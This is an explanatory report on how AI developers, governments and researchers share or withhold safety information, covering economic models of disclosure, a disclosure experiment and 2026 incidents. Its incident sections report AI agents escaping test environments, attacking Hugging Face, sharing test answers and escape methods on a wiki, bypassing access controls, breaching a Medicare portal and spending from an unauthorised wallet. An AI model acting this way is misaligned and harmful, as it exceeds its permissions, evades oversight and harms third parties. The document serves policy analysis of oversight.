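# Sharing proprietary AI safety information between companies, governments and researchers

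## The safety information AI companies hold and who else needs it

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers learn things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how much a model would help someone build a weapon, or how often its safeguards fail. Proprietary safety information is the part of this knowledge that a developer keeps from its rivals and the public. A developer may withhold a fact because a competitor would profit from it, a criminal could use it, or it is embarrassing. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason applies.

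Insurers, governments and ordinary users bear the risks of AI systems but mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Rival developers lack this information too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that failures one organization discovers often stay unknown to the others until they happen again. This finding rests on expert judgment rather than a count of cases, and several of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies. The paper drew on more than twenty specialists from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in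 importance among the field's priorities.

### Six kinds of information

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Training methods are the data, techniques and computing power used to produce the weights. Test results show what the model can do and how well it withstands red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Safeguard designs cover the measures meant to prevent dangerous answers, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output and checking who gets access to what. Companies also hold records of incidents and of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Usage logs record what customers asked and what the model answered.

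Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out who might receive what. Their scheme sends details of training and deployment to government alone. Risk assessments, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards go to government, to other developers that contribute information in return, and to independent experts in universities and civil society. Put beside the damage a leak could do, the needs look roughly like this:

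| Kind of information | Who would be safer for knowing it | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Government testers and outside evaluators, who need to examine the model but not to own a copy | Anyone could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer would lose its main asset |
| Training methods | Governments preparing for the next models | Rivals would get expensive research free |
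| Test results | Governments, developers of similar models, outside experts | Attackers would learn what the model is good for |
| Safeguard designs | Other developers, government testers, outside experts | Attackers would learn what they have to get round |
| Incident and near-miss records | Anyone who runs a similar system | Lawsuits, bad press, imitators |
| Usage logs | Governments and developers tracking the same abusers | Customers would lose their privacy |

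Some developers publish their weights, but for those that sell access to a closed model, the weights are the most attractive target for theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and warns that stolen weights could circulate without any of the usual protections against misuse. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed. Other AI secrets have been stolen, though. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit. Outsiders therefore usually get structured access, which lets them examine a model under set conditions without ever holding a copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access of this kind, including non-public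 tools and safeguard details.

Other company documents are much less dangerous to share. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats organization charts, board minutes and similar documents as having relatively low security sensitivity, though some could hurt a company's reputation. A developer therefore has a weaker case for refusing to explain who approved a release than for refusing to hand over model weights.

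Usage logs contain both commercial and safety information. Kolt and colleagues would share statistics on how people use a model with government only, but would let other developers and independent experts see records of users who broke the rules on biology. They concede that the line between the two kinds of information is blurred elsewhere too. For example, a technique for making a model behave as intended is a safety measure, but it may also be part of what makes the product good. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and their evaluators described arguments and redactions over this overlap.

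Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report could describe the hazardous use of a model and omit its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. This works if the lesson concerns what the user did, but if the training caused the incident, another developer would need the omitted training details.

### Sharing, reporting and publishing

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a nonprofit that leading AI developers fund and use to exchange safety information. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and objects to the common use of "sharing" for any movement of information out of a company. As the Forum defines it, information sharing is continuous. Companies, researchers and governments exchange findings with one another so that they can learn collectively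 and prevent problems. Incident reporting begins only when an event meets a set definition. A company then formally notifies an authority within a fixed period, and the information flows one way, for the purpose of oversight. Sharing is usually voluntary, whereas the duty to report usually comes from a law, an order or an agreement.

The difference matters in practice for near misses. Most fall below the threshold for a formal report, yet they may be the best early warning anyone gets, and the Forum wants companies to share them through voluntary channels. It also warns lawmakers against making membership of a sharing group trigger reporting duties, because companies would then share less. This is plausible, but it is also what one would expect from a body the companies fund. There is an opposite risk that a company tells its peers about an event and treats the matter as closed. Telling the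 Forum does not fulfil a duty to tell the state. The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency two days after the brief.

The Forum's comparison leaves out publication. On the same dimensions, publication happens once, usually at a time the company chooses. It reaches everyone, including attackers, and its purpose is to let the public and other scientists judge for themselves. A developer can attach conditions to a document it shares with a rival or an agency, but it cannot bind every reader of a web page or withdraw the information once it is public.

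AI companies may share different amounts of the same finding with different audiences, as a case from December 2026 shows. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and that the newer US "post-quantum" encryption standards do not share them, but they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also do not say when they told each other, or in how much detail.

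### What "trust" has to cover

The Forum describes information sharing as "heavily trust-dependent". The word covers several expectations, and an arrangement can meet one of them while failing another.

Whoever shares safety information expects the recipient to keep it secret, which depends on both the recipient's computer security and its people. According to Reuters, AI companies worry that staff of independent evaluators (outside bodies that test a developer's models or check its safety claims) could take what they learn at one company to a competitor. Measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

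Whoever shares information also expects the recipient to use it only as agreed. A rival could keep a report confidential and still use it to improve its own product, and a regulator could keep it confidential and still use it to open a case. To prevent this, a use limit restricts what the recipient may do with the information, separately from whom it may tell. Under the use limit in the FMF's agreement among its members, recipients may apply what they learn only to listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models and strengthening safeguards.

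A third expectation is that the recipient be competent and independent. Kolt and colleagues ask that a government recipient understand what it receives, have the staff and legal authority to act, and have reason to act impartially. Without these, disclosure is pointless even if the recipient neither leaks nor misuses the information. Independence is a current concern in the United States, where officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

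Finally, the recipient expects the giver to have told the truth and left out nothing important. Kolt and colleagues list misreporting, whether careless or deliberate, among the main threats to any such scheme. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false reports. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a reported test and find that the score was false, but won't know to repeat a test that the company ran and never mentioned.

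Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. Higher levels also require the company to show auditors more of its secrets, so a leak, which is the company's first worry about sharing, could do more damage.

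### An example: a way round the biology safeguards

Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, and confirms that it can get its own model to help with biological weapons. Because other companies build their safeguards on similar ideas, the jailbreak probably works on their models too, though the developer has not checked. The developer has found no sign in its usage logs that anyone has done harm with it, and a fix will take some time. What should the developer tell its rivals, the government, and a university laboratory that studies how safeguards fail?

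The rivals need enough information to check whether their own models have the same weakness. A bare warning poses little risk to the developer but may leave the rivals searching for weeks. The method itself would let them test at once, but it is dangerous and may reveal how the developer's defenses work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Rivals outside the Forum are not part of its sharing agreement, though their models may be just as exposed.

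A government that learns of the weakness can compare it with what it knows about people who want such weapons and ask several developers whether they are affected, which no company can do. Some arrangements for sharing this kind of information already exist. OpenAI describes ongoing work with the UK AISI, which began red-teaming the company's biology safeguards in May 2025 and did not tie the effort to any one product launch. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models for this work.

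It is less clear whether the developer *must* tell a government, because a weakness that nobody has exploited may not count as an incident. Company policies also leave developers some discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The paper gave this commitment half marks because it was vague.

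The university laboratory might explain why one method defeats several companies' models, or show that a proposed fix does not work. To do this, it needs either the method or controlled access to a model on which to test it. Kolt and colleagues list measures against jailbreaks among the biosecurity information that independent experts should receive. They also require those experts to maintain highly effective information security, which many university laboratories would struggle to demonstrate. Academics also normally expect to publish, and publishing before the fix is in place would reveal the method to everyone.

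It is also hard for the developer to decide when to disclose a vulnerability. Each person it tells before it has a fix could leak the details, but waiting leaves rivals' models exposed to anyone who finds the same attack independently, when the developer could have warned them.

### From 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised to share information on managing AI risks, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched the same month. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models. In December 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes reported a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which NIST said took place before the model's release. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. That March, all the Forum's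 members signed an agreement to share information, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In June 2026 the Federal Register (2026) printed Executive Order 14409, which orders a classified process for deciding when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model".

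## Why a company discloses or withholds bad news about its own models

The law requires AI companies to report only some of the faults they find in their models, and they decide whether to disclose the rest. Economists have an old argument that a company will disclose even mediocre results, because others will take silence as a sign of something worse. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling.

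Suppose five firms have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know that there is one firm at each score, but not which is which. Each firm can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all five stay silent, a buyer's best guess about any of them is the average, 3. Firms 4 and 5 score higher than that, so they publish. The silent firms now average 2, so firm 3 publishes. Firms 1 and 2 then average 1.5, so firm 2 publishes too. Publishing makes no difference to firm 1, because buyers can already work out its score.

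If the AI industry worked like this, governments would not need to force disclosure, only to keep published claims honest and easy to make. In several other markets, though, voluntary disclosure stops before everyone has disclosed. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions restaurants that did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, and universities that publicized only the rankings in which they did well.

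### What the argument assumes

In the example, the only downside of publishing is that it reveals the firm's score. AI companies have more to lose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of disclosing information about models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research and safety testing. If a developer reveals how much of its computing power goes to these models, rivals learn something about its research strategy and may speed up their own work in response. Attackers, or the model itself, could use a description of the model's safeguards to get around them. Disclosing that a model works for long stretches with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention.

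Even a modest downside to publishing can stop the unraveling. Suppose the downside is equivalent to losing slightly more than one point of score. Firm 5 still publishes, and then firm 4 does. But firm 3 would gain only one point by separating itself from firms 1 and 2, so it stays silent. Buyers can then no longer conclude that a silent firm has the worst score, because firm 3, with its middling score, is silent too.

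Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these drawbacks. A company can publish a summary, briefly delay publication, or give the details in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator. This should work fairly well for trade secrets, but it works less well for embarrassing facts because, as they concede, a regulator who reads a confidential report may still find the company's practices inadequate. They reply that the company benefits from catching a weakness before it causes an incident. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but a company can fix what it finds without telling anyone. Their argument is more persuasive for weaknesses that the company misses. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The staff member could not have done this if Anthropic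 had kept the system to itself.

Disclosure can also create legal risk. Jin and colleagues cite economic models in which a drug company stays quiet about possible health risks because it fears lawsuits, and in which a firm holds back even good results because publishing them would make later silence harder to explain. The second motive could matter to AI companies, which release new models every few months and can't know how the next one will score.

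Buyers in the example can trust whatever a firm publishes, but outsiders can rarely confirm what a developer reports about its internal models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could therefore understate the risks. They consider the incentive to mislead weak because a company can be caught out later through its written record, but that requires somebody to discover the truth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

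The example also assumes that every firm knows its own score and that buyers know this. An AI company that says nothing about a danger may not have looked for it. Sellers can exploit this by not collecting data on quality, so that nobody can demand it later. Charnock and colleagues cite a similar worry that AI companies under pressure to publish what they learn about their internal governance may avoid examining it too closely.

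Buyers in the example always prefer a higher safety score, but many of an AI company's customers care more about what the model can do. Bad news can even sound like boasting, since a model must be capable to get round its controls. In July 2026 OpenAI published a candid report on an internal model that had behaved so badly that the company took it offline and built new safeguards. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not share the report on its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype.

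### An experiment on how people read silence

Unraveling also requires listeners to assume that whoever stays silent is hiding the worst. Jin and colleagues tested this at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. Each played 45 rounds with anonymous partners who changed at random. In each round, a computer showed one player, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could either report it truthfully or withhold it, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the true number. According to the theory, senders should report everything above 1, and receivers who get no report should guess 1.

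The experiment had three versions. In one, players kept the same role throughout and never learned the outcome of a round. In another, they switched roles at random and still never learned the outcome. In the third, they also switched roles, but after every round both players saw the true number, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
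|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a blank screen | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess at a blank screen | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders with high numbers behaved much as the theory predicts, but more than half of the senders who had a 2 and received no feedback stayed silent. Silence was the better choice for them, because receivers who saw no number guessed about half a point too high, which put their average guess slightly above 2. Senders seem to have understood this, since their answers were close to the truth when the researchers later asked them what receivers had guessed on average. Receivers were less accurate about senders, and underestimated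 how often they reported a 2 or a 3.

Receivers became suspicious enough of silence only when they found out repeatedly, right after guessing, what number a silent sender had withheld. Over the last fifteen rounds with this feedback, they guessed 1.50 on average when the true figure was 1.46, so the error had almost disappeared. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some players how often senders had reported each number, but this summary made no significant difference to later guesses. Multiplying the stakes by ten did not noticeably improve receivers' guesses either.

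People who depend on AI companies rarely get feedback of that kind. If a developer doesn't mention a failed safety test, its customers may never find out, or may find out only months later. Insurers and regulators are likely to be more suspicious than students playing for an average of about $27, but they lack the feedback the students had. The experiment also leaves out lawsuits, trade secrets and lies, so it shows that withholding bad news can be profitable even when disclosing it costs nothing.

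### What AI companies promise and publish

If silence about middling results is fairly safe, we would expect companies to publish flattering facts freely and awkward ones inconsistently. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found something like this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the following year on 30 points, using the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, but did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations.

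The number of companies found to share information depended heavily on what counted as sharing. All 16 belonged to a forum for exchanging information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only seven belonged to a forum that, as far as the researchers could tell, passed on information about risks. Nine had shared information with other companies. Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shared non-public information with a government, through agreements that let the US institute test their models.

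These figures count only sharing that left public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some companies may not have had permission to reveal what they had told a government or a rival. Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no evidence, and the theory assumes that buyers treat silence the same way. Unless real buyers do so, a company has little reason to fear a low score.

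Companies' promises about future sharing are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve developers on whether they commit to sharing information with industry peers and government. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90% for firmly committing to share and specifying who will learn what. Amazon got 75% and Google DeepMind 50%, but seven of the twelve got 25% or less. OpenAI got 10% because its framework mentions working with government and industry bodies without specifying what it would share, yet it is one of the two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing with government. Companies evidently sometimes share without having promised to. They may also fail to share what they promised, which the study did not check.

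A company's lawyers have reason to prefer vague wording, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise to share what seems appropriate is hard to violate. Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August it had changed the wording in its framework to "we may notify".

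Companies that publish bad news about their models can look worse than those that don't. METR's 2026 collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew on 24 cases from public documents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had misbehaved. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had probably just described more of its cases in enough detail to count, so the difference doesn't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. Companies taking part in a METR assessment supplied two more incidents, but only anonymously.

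### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI handled this as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. On August 26 it published a 37-page account, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research released their own 91-page analysis, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI was much slower to disclose an earlier episode. On May 24 its agents began posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where they left one another thousands of messages, sharing answers to their test tasks and ways to escape the restricted environments they ran in. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki's logs show visitors from OpenAI's own network browsing as a person would on June 21, and that the agents stopped posting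 the next day. Someone at the company had presumably noticed, but OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the episode until September 5, the day after outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction of the deleted pages.

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behavior that a model's developers did not authorize or want, largely as a research question. It published findings about misalignment in research reports, whereas a security breach set off a formal response. It also considered the wiki posts similar to behavior it had already described. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient, because a company can publish research whenever it likes. No outside rule clearly settled whether OpenAI had to report the posts. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious breaches and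 serious harm, but the wiki posts do not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI admitted that its disclosure practices "need to expand", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

Later that month the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By October 16 its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, described some of the latest. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from the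 wallet to finish a task.

The reports contain details that other developers could use. In the hospital case, for example, an automated grader did not consistently flag the agent's behavior, so any company that trains agents with such graders has a reason to check its own. But OpenAI did not name the government website, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents it has left off the page.

Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. It did not learn of three of the four latest ones until August or September. The most recent incident on the page, in which an automated grader tried to file fraudulent reports, happened on October 6, and OpenAI found and published it within ten days. By then, the company had extended its monitoring for misalignment to all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation runs,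 which may explain the shorter delay.

The delays are easiest to follow in the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, saying it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

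OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay was a failure of monitoring. The second is harder to excuse, though the company may have spent part of it working out what the agent had done. It also emailed its report to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long. But the documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

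### Whether disclosure brought the legal trouble

A cautious lawyer at another AI company could look at what happened to OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 and advise saying as little as possible. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

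The dates do not support that advice very well. The FTC opened its inquiry over the summer. By early September, fifteen states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general was investigating, according to The Next Web. OpenAI published its first batch of incident reports more than a week after that. California's suit concerns an attack on another company, which would probably have found out and had good reason to complain, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the attack quiet for long.

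Staying silent about the wiki didn't protect OpenAI either. The agents had posted their messages on a public site, and hundreds of the agents used names that pointed to the company or its research. Outsiders reconstructed what had happened from the edit history, and OpenAI then had to explain both the agents' behavior and its own silence.

The Medicare breach better supports the cautious lawyer's case for silence. Services Australia had not noticed the breach in almost three months and learned of it only from OpenAI's email. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the episode strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI might have avoided all of this by saying nothing. Albanese complained partly about the delay, so an earlier report would probably have harmed the company less, though it would still have done some harm.

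A company that cares only about its own losses would stay silent about an incident whenever the loss from later exposure, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is less than the loss from disclosing. If exposure would cause four times the loss that disclosure would, the company does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one in four. That chance was high for the wiki posts, because anyone could read the site's history, but it was probably low for the Medicare breach and the cryptocurrency wallet. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least reliable for the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover on their own.

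Subpoenas change this calculation somewhat, because an agency can demand records that a company never published, though only if those records exist. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach because it had searched billions of past runs for problems. A company that skipped such a review would have had nothing to disclose or hand over. A safe harbor, a legal promise not to penalize a company for what it reports, could make disclosure less risky. But it would do little to make a reluctant company look for problems unless it also required monitoring.

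## Sharing between competing AI companies

When an AI company tells a rival about a weakness it has found, the company bears the burden of sharing and the rival gets most of the benefit. A self-interested company will therefore share such information regularly only if it expects useful information in return. Most sharing between competitors depends on this expectation.

Suppose six companies each discover one safety problem a month. A company that shares its problem loses 3 points, in staff time and exposed secrets, and each of the other five gains 1 point. If all six share, each company gains 5 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. A company that keeps quiet while the others share gains 5 and loses nothing. If all six keep quiet for this reason, none of them gains anything.

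Sharing can still work if it repeats every month, because the others can cut off a company that stays silent for a month. That company saves 3 points once and then loses 2 in every later month, so it is worse off within two months. But the others have to notice the silence, which is hard when the company has failed to mention a problem nobody else knew about.

### Free riding on a rival's security work

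Economists studied this problem in cybersecurity after the US government began encouraging information sharing and analysis centers, industry bodies through which companies warn one another about attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms that join such a body. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and tries to keep its total expected cost low. For firm 1, that cost is

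P(x1, s2 × x2) × L1 + x1

Here x1 and x2 are the two firms' security spending, s2 is the fraction of its security work that firm 2 shares, and L1 is what a breach would cost firm 1. P is the probability of a breach, which falls when firm 1 spends more or receives more of firm 2's security work.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared work protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and each shares half its work, both cut their spending to about $6.7 million, because half of the other firm's $6.7 million makes up the missing $3.3 million. Each firm is as secure as before and spends a third less.

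In more general versions of the model, sharing can make a firm more or less secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared work cuts its own spending by about 8%, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the extra risk. The public might not be better off, because L1 includes only the firm's own losses, and most of the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack would fall on people with no connection to the company.

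These results assume that somebody makes the firms share. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share, both shared nothing. Sharing doesn't directly protect the firm that shares, and it lets the other firm spend less on security, so the other firm has less security work to share in return. The paper cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told one of the sharing centers.

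Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's losses from breaches, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about the other's losses as much as its own, and the payments would cancel out on average. However, whoever ran the scheme would need to know how likely each breach was and what it cost, which nobody can calculate with any confidence for a catastrophe that has never happened.

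The model also leaves out the possibility that a firm profits from a rival's breach, which would give that firm another reason to withhold safety information. AI companies compete for many of the same customers, so a scandal at one could bring business to the others. A bad enough scandal could instead lead to strict regulation of all of them, which is probably the best selfish reason to help a careless rival.

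### When sharing helps a company sell

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers and reached a more hopeful result. Their two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Firm 1's sales are

a − b × (its own price) + c × (its rival's price) + B1

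The closer substitutes the products are, the larger c is. B1 is the effect of security on firm 1's sales:

B1 = t1 − k × t2 + d × t2 × s2 − leakage cost

The firms invest t1 and t2 in security, and s2 is how much firm 2 shares, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Firm 1 loses some customers when firm 2 invests in security, and k measures this loss. Firm 1 gains some customers when firm 2 shares, because they expect firm 1 to learn from what it receives, and d measures this gain. The leakage cost is the business firm 1 loses because news of its breaches might leak, and it grows as firm 1 shares more.

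If d is positive and k is not too large, both firms share some information, but neither shares everything. When one firm shares more, the other also shares more and invests more in security, instead of free riding. Larger firms share more because they have more sales to gain.

More surprisingly, firms share more when they compete more closely. If firm 1 shares, firm 2's customers become more confident and firm 2 can raise its price. Firm 1 can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. A firm gains more from its rival's higher price when the two compete more closely. Some of the reward for sharing therefore comes from customers paying higher prices, although in the model sharing still leaves society better off overall.

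For AI companies, d is probably not large. For it to be large, one developer's customers would have to trust that developer more because another developer sends it safety findings. Some business customers might, but the companies share in confidence, so customers know at most who belongs to a sharing group and can't see what each member contributes. A company could then improve its reputation by joining and still contribute almost nothing. If d is negative, neither firm in the model shares.

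Gal-Or and Ghose also considered security costs that grow with sales. In that case, sharing can lower a rival's cost per sale and help it cut prices, so firms have less reason to share. This seems relevant to AI, because a filter that checks every answer uses computing power each time. A developer that gives away a cheaper filter helps its rivals undercut it. We should therefore expect AI companies to share warnings about attacks more readily than they share their most efficient defenses.

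### When knowing a rival's progress adds risk

Companies can also tell one another how capable their models are, and this may be dangerous even if nobody misuses the information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, M, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

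How much teams mind losing also varies from race to race. This is the model's enmity parameter, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The paper compares three information conditions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, M / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose higher safety levels than less capable ones. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

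For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, capability matters more (e = 1, M = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters less (e = 0.5, M = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but AI companies test their own models and can hardly avoid knowing roughly how good they are. The useful comparison for them is therefore between the last two columns, where sharing raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one race and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the other.

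*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Luck also matters in its model, and a number m sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A firm or state beats its rival with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)). In the main example, where enmity is quite high, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race riskier than private knowledge does when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower and luck matters more. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

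Rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. The space race shows the danger of openness, since the public launch of Sputnik made the United States hurry. These cases make the effects more plausible but don't test them, and both concern states rather than companies.

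AI companies differ from the competitors in these race models. They release new AI models every few months instead of finishing one race, and they publish test scores, so rivals already know a good deal about released models. Sharing would add most to what rivals know about unreleased ones. For example, the joint statement on cryptography by Anthropic and OpenAI was a security warning, but it also revealed to every competitor that both companies had unreleased models able to find weaknesses in cryptography.

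More information can also make it easier for companies to agree to slow down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) used the same race model to study a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge makes losing the race less painful, so companies take fewer risks to win. When every company knows the others' capabilities, there are often more versions of the pledge that all of them would accept.

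A leader might share technology to persuade a laggard to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which other states give up nuclear weapons and nuclear states help them with civilian nuclear power. The laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the prize for winning is very large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is moderate. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share.

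This suggests treating safety information and capability information differently. Sharing a better way to block jailbreaks makes it easier for every company to make its models safe and reveals little about who is ahead. Sharing a report that a model can plan a cyberattack on its own does reveal who is ahead, but a rival may need that report to know what to test for in its own models.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed

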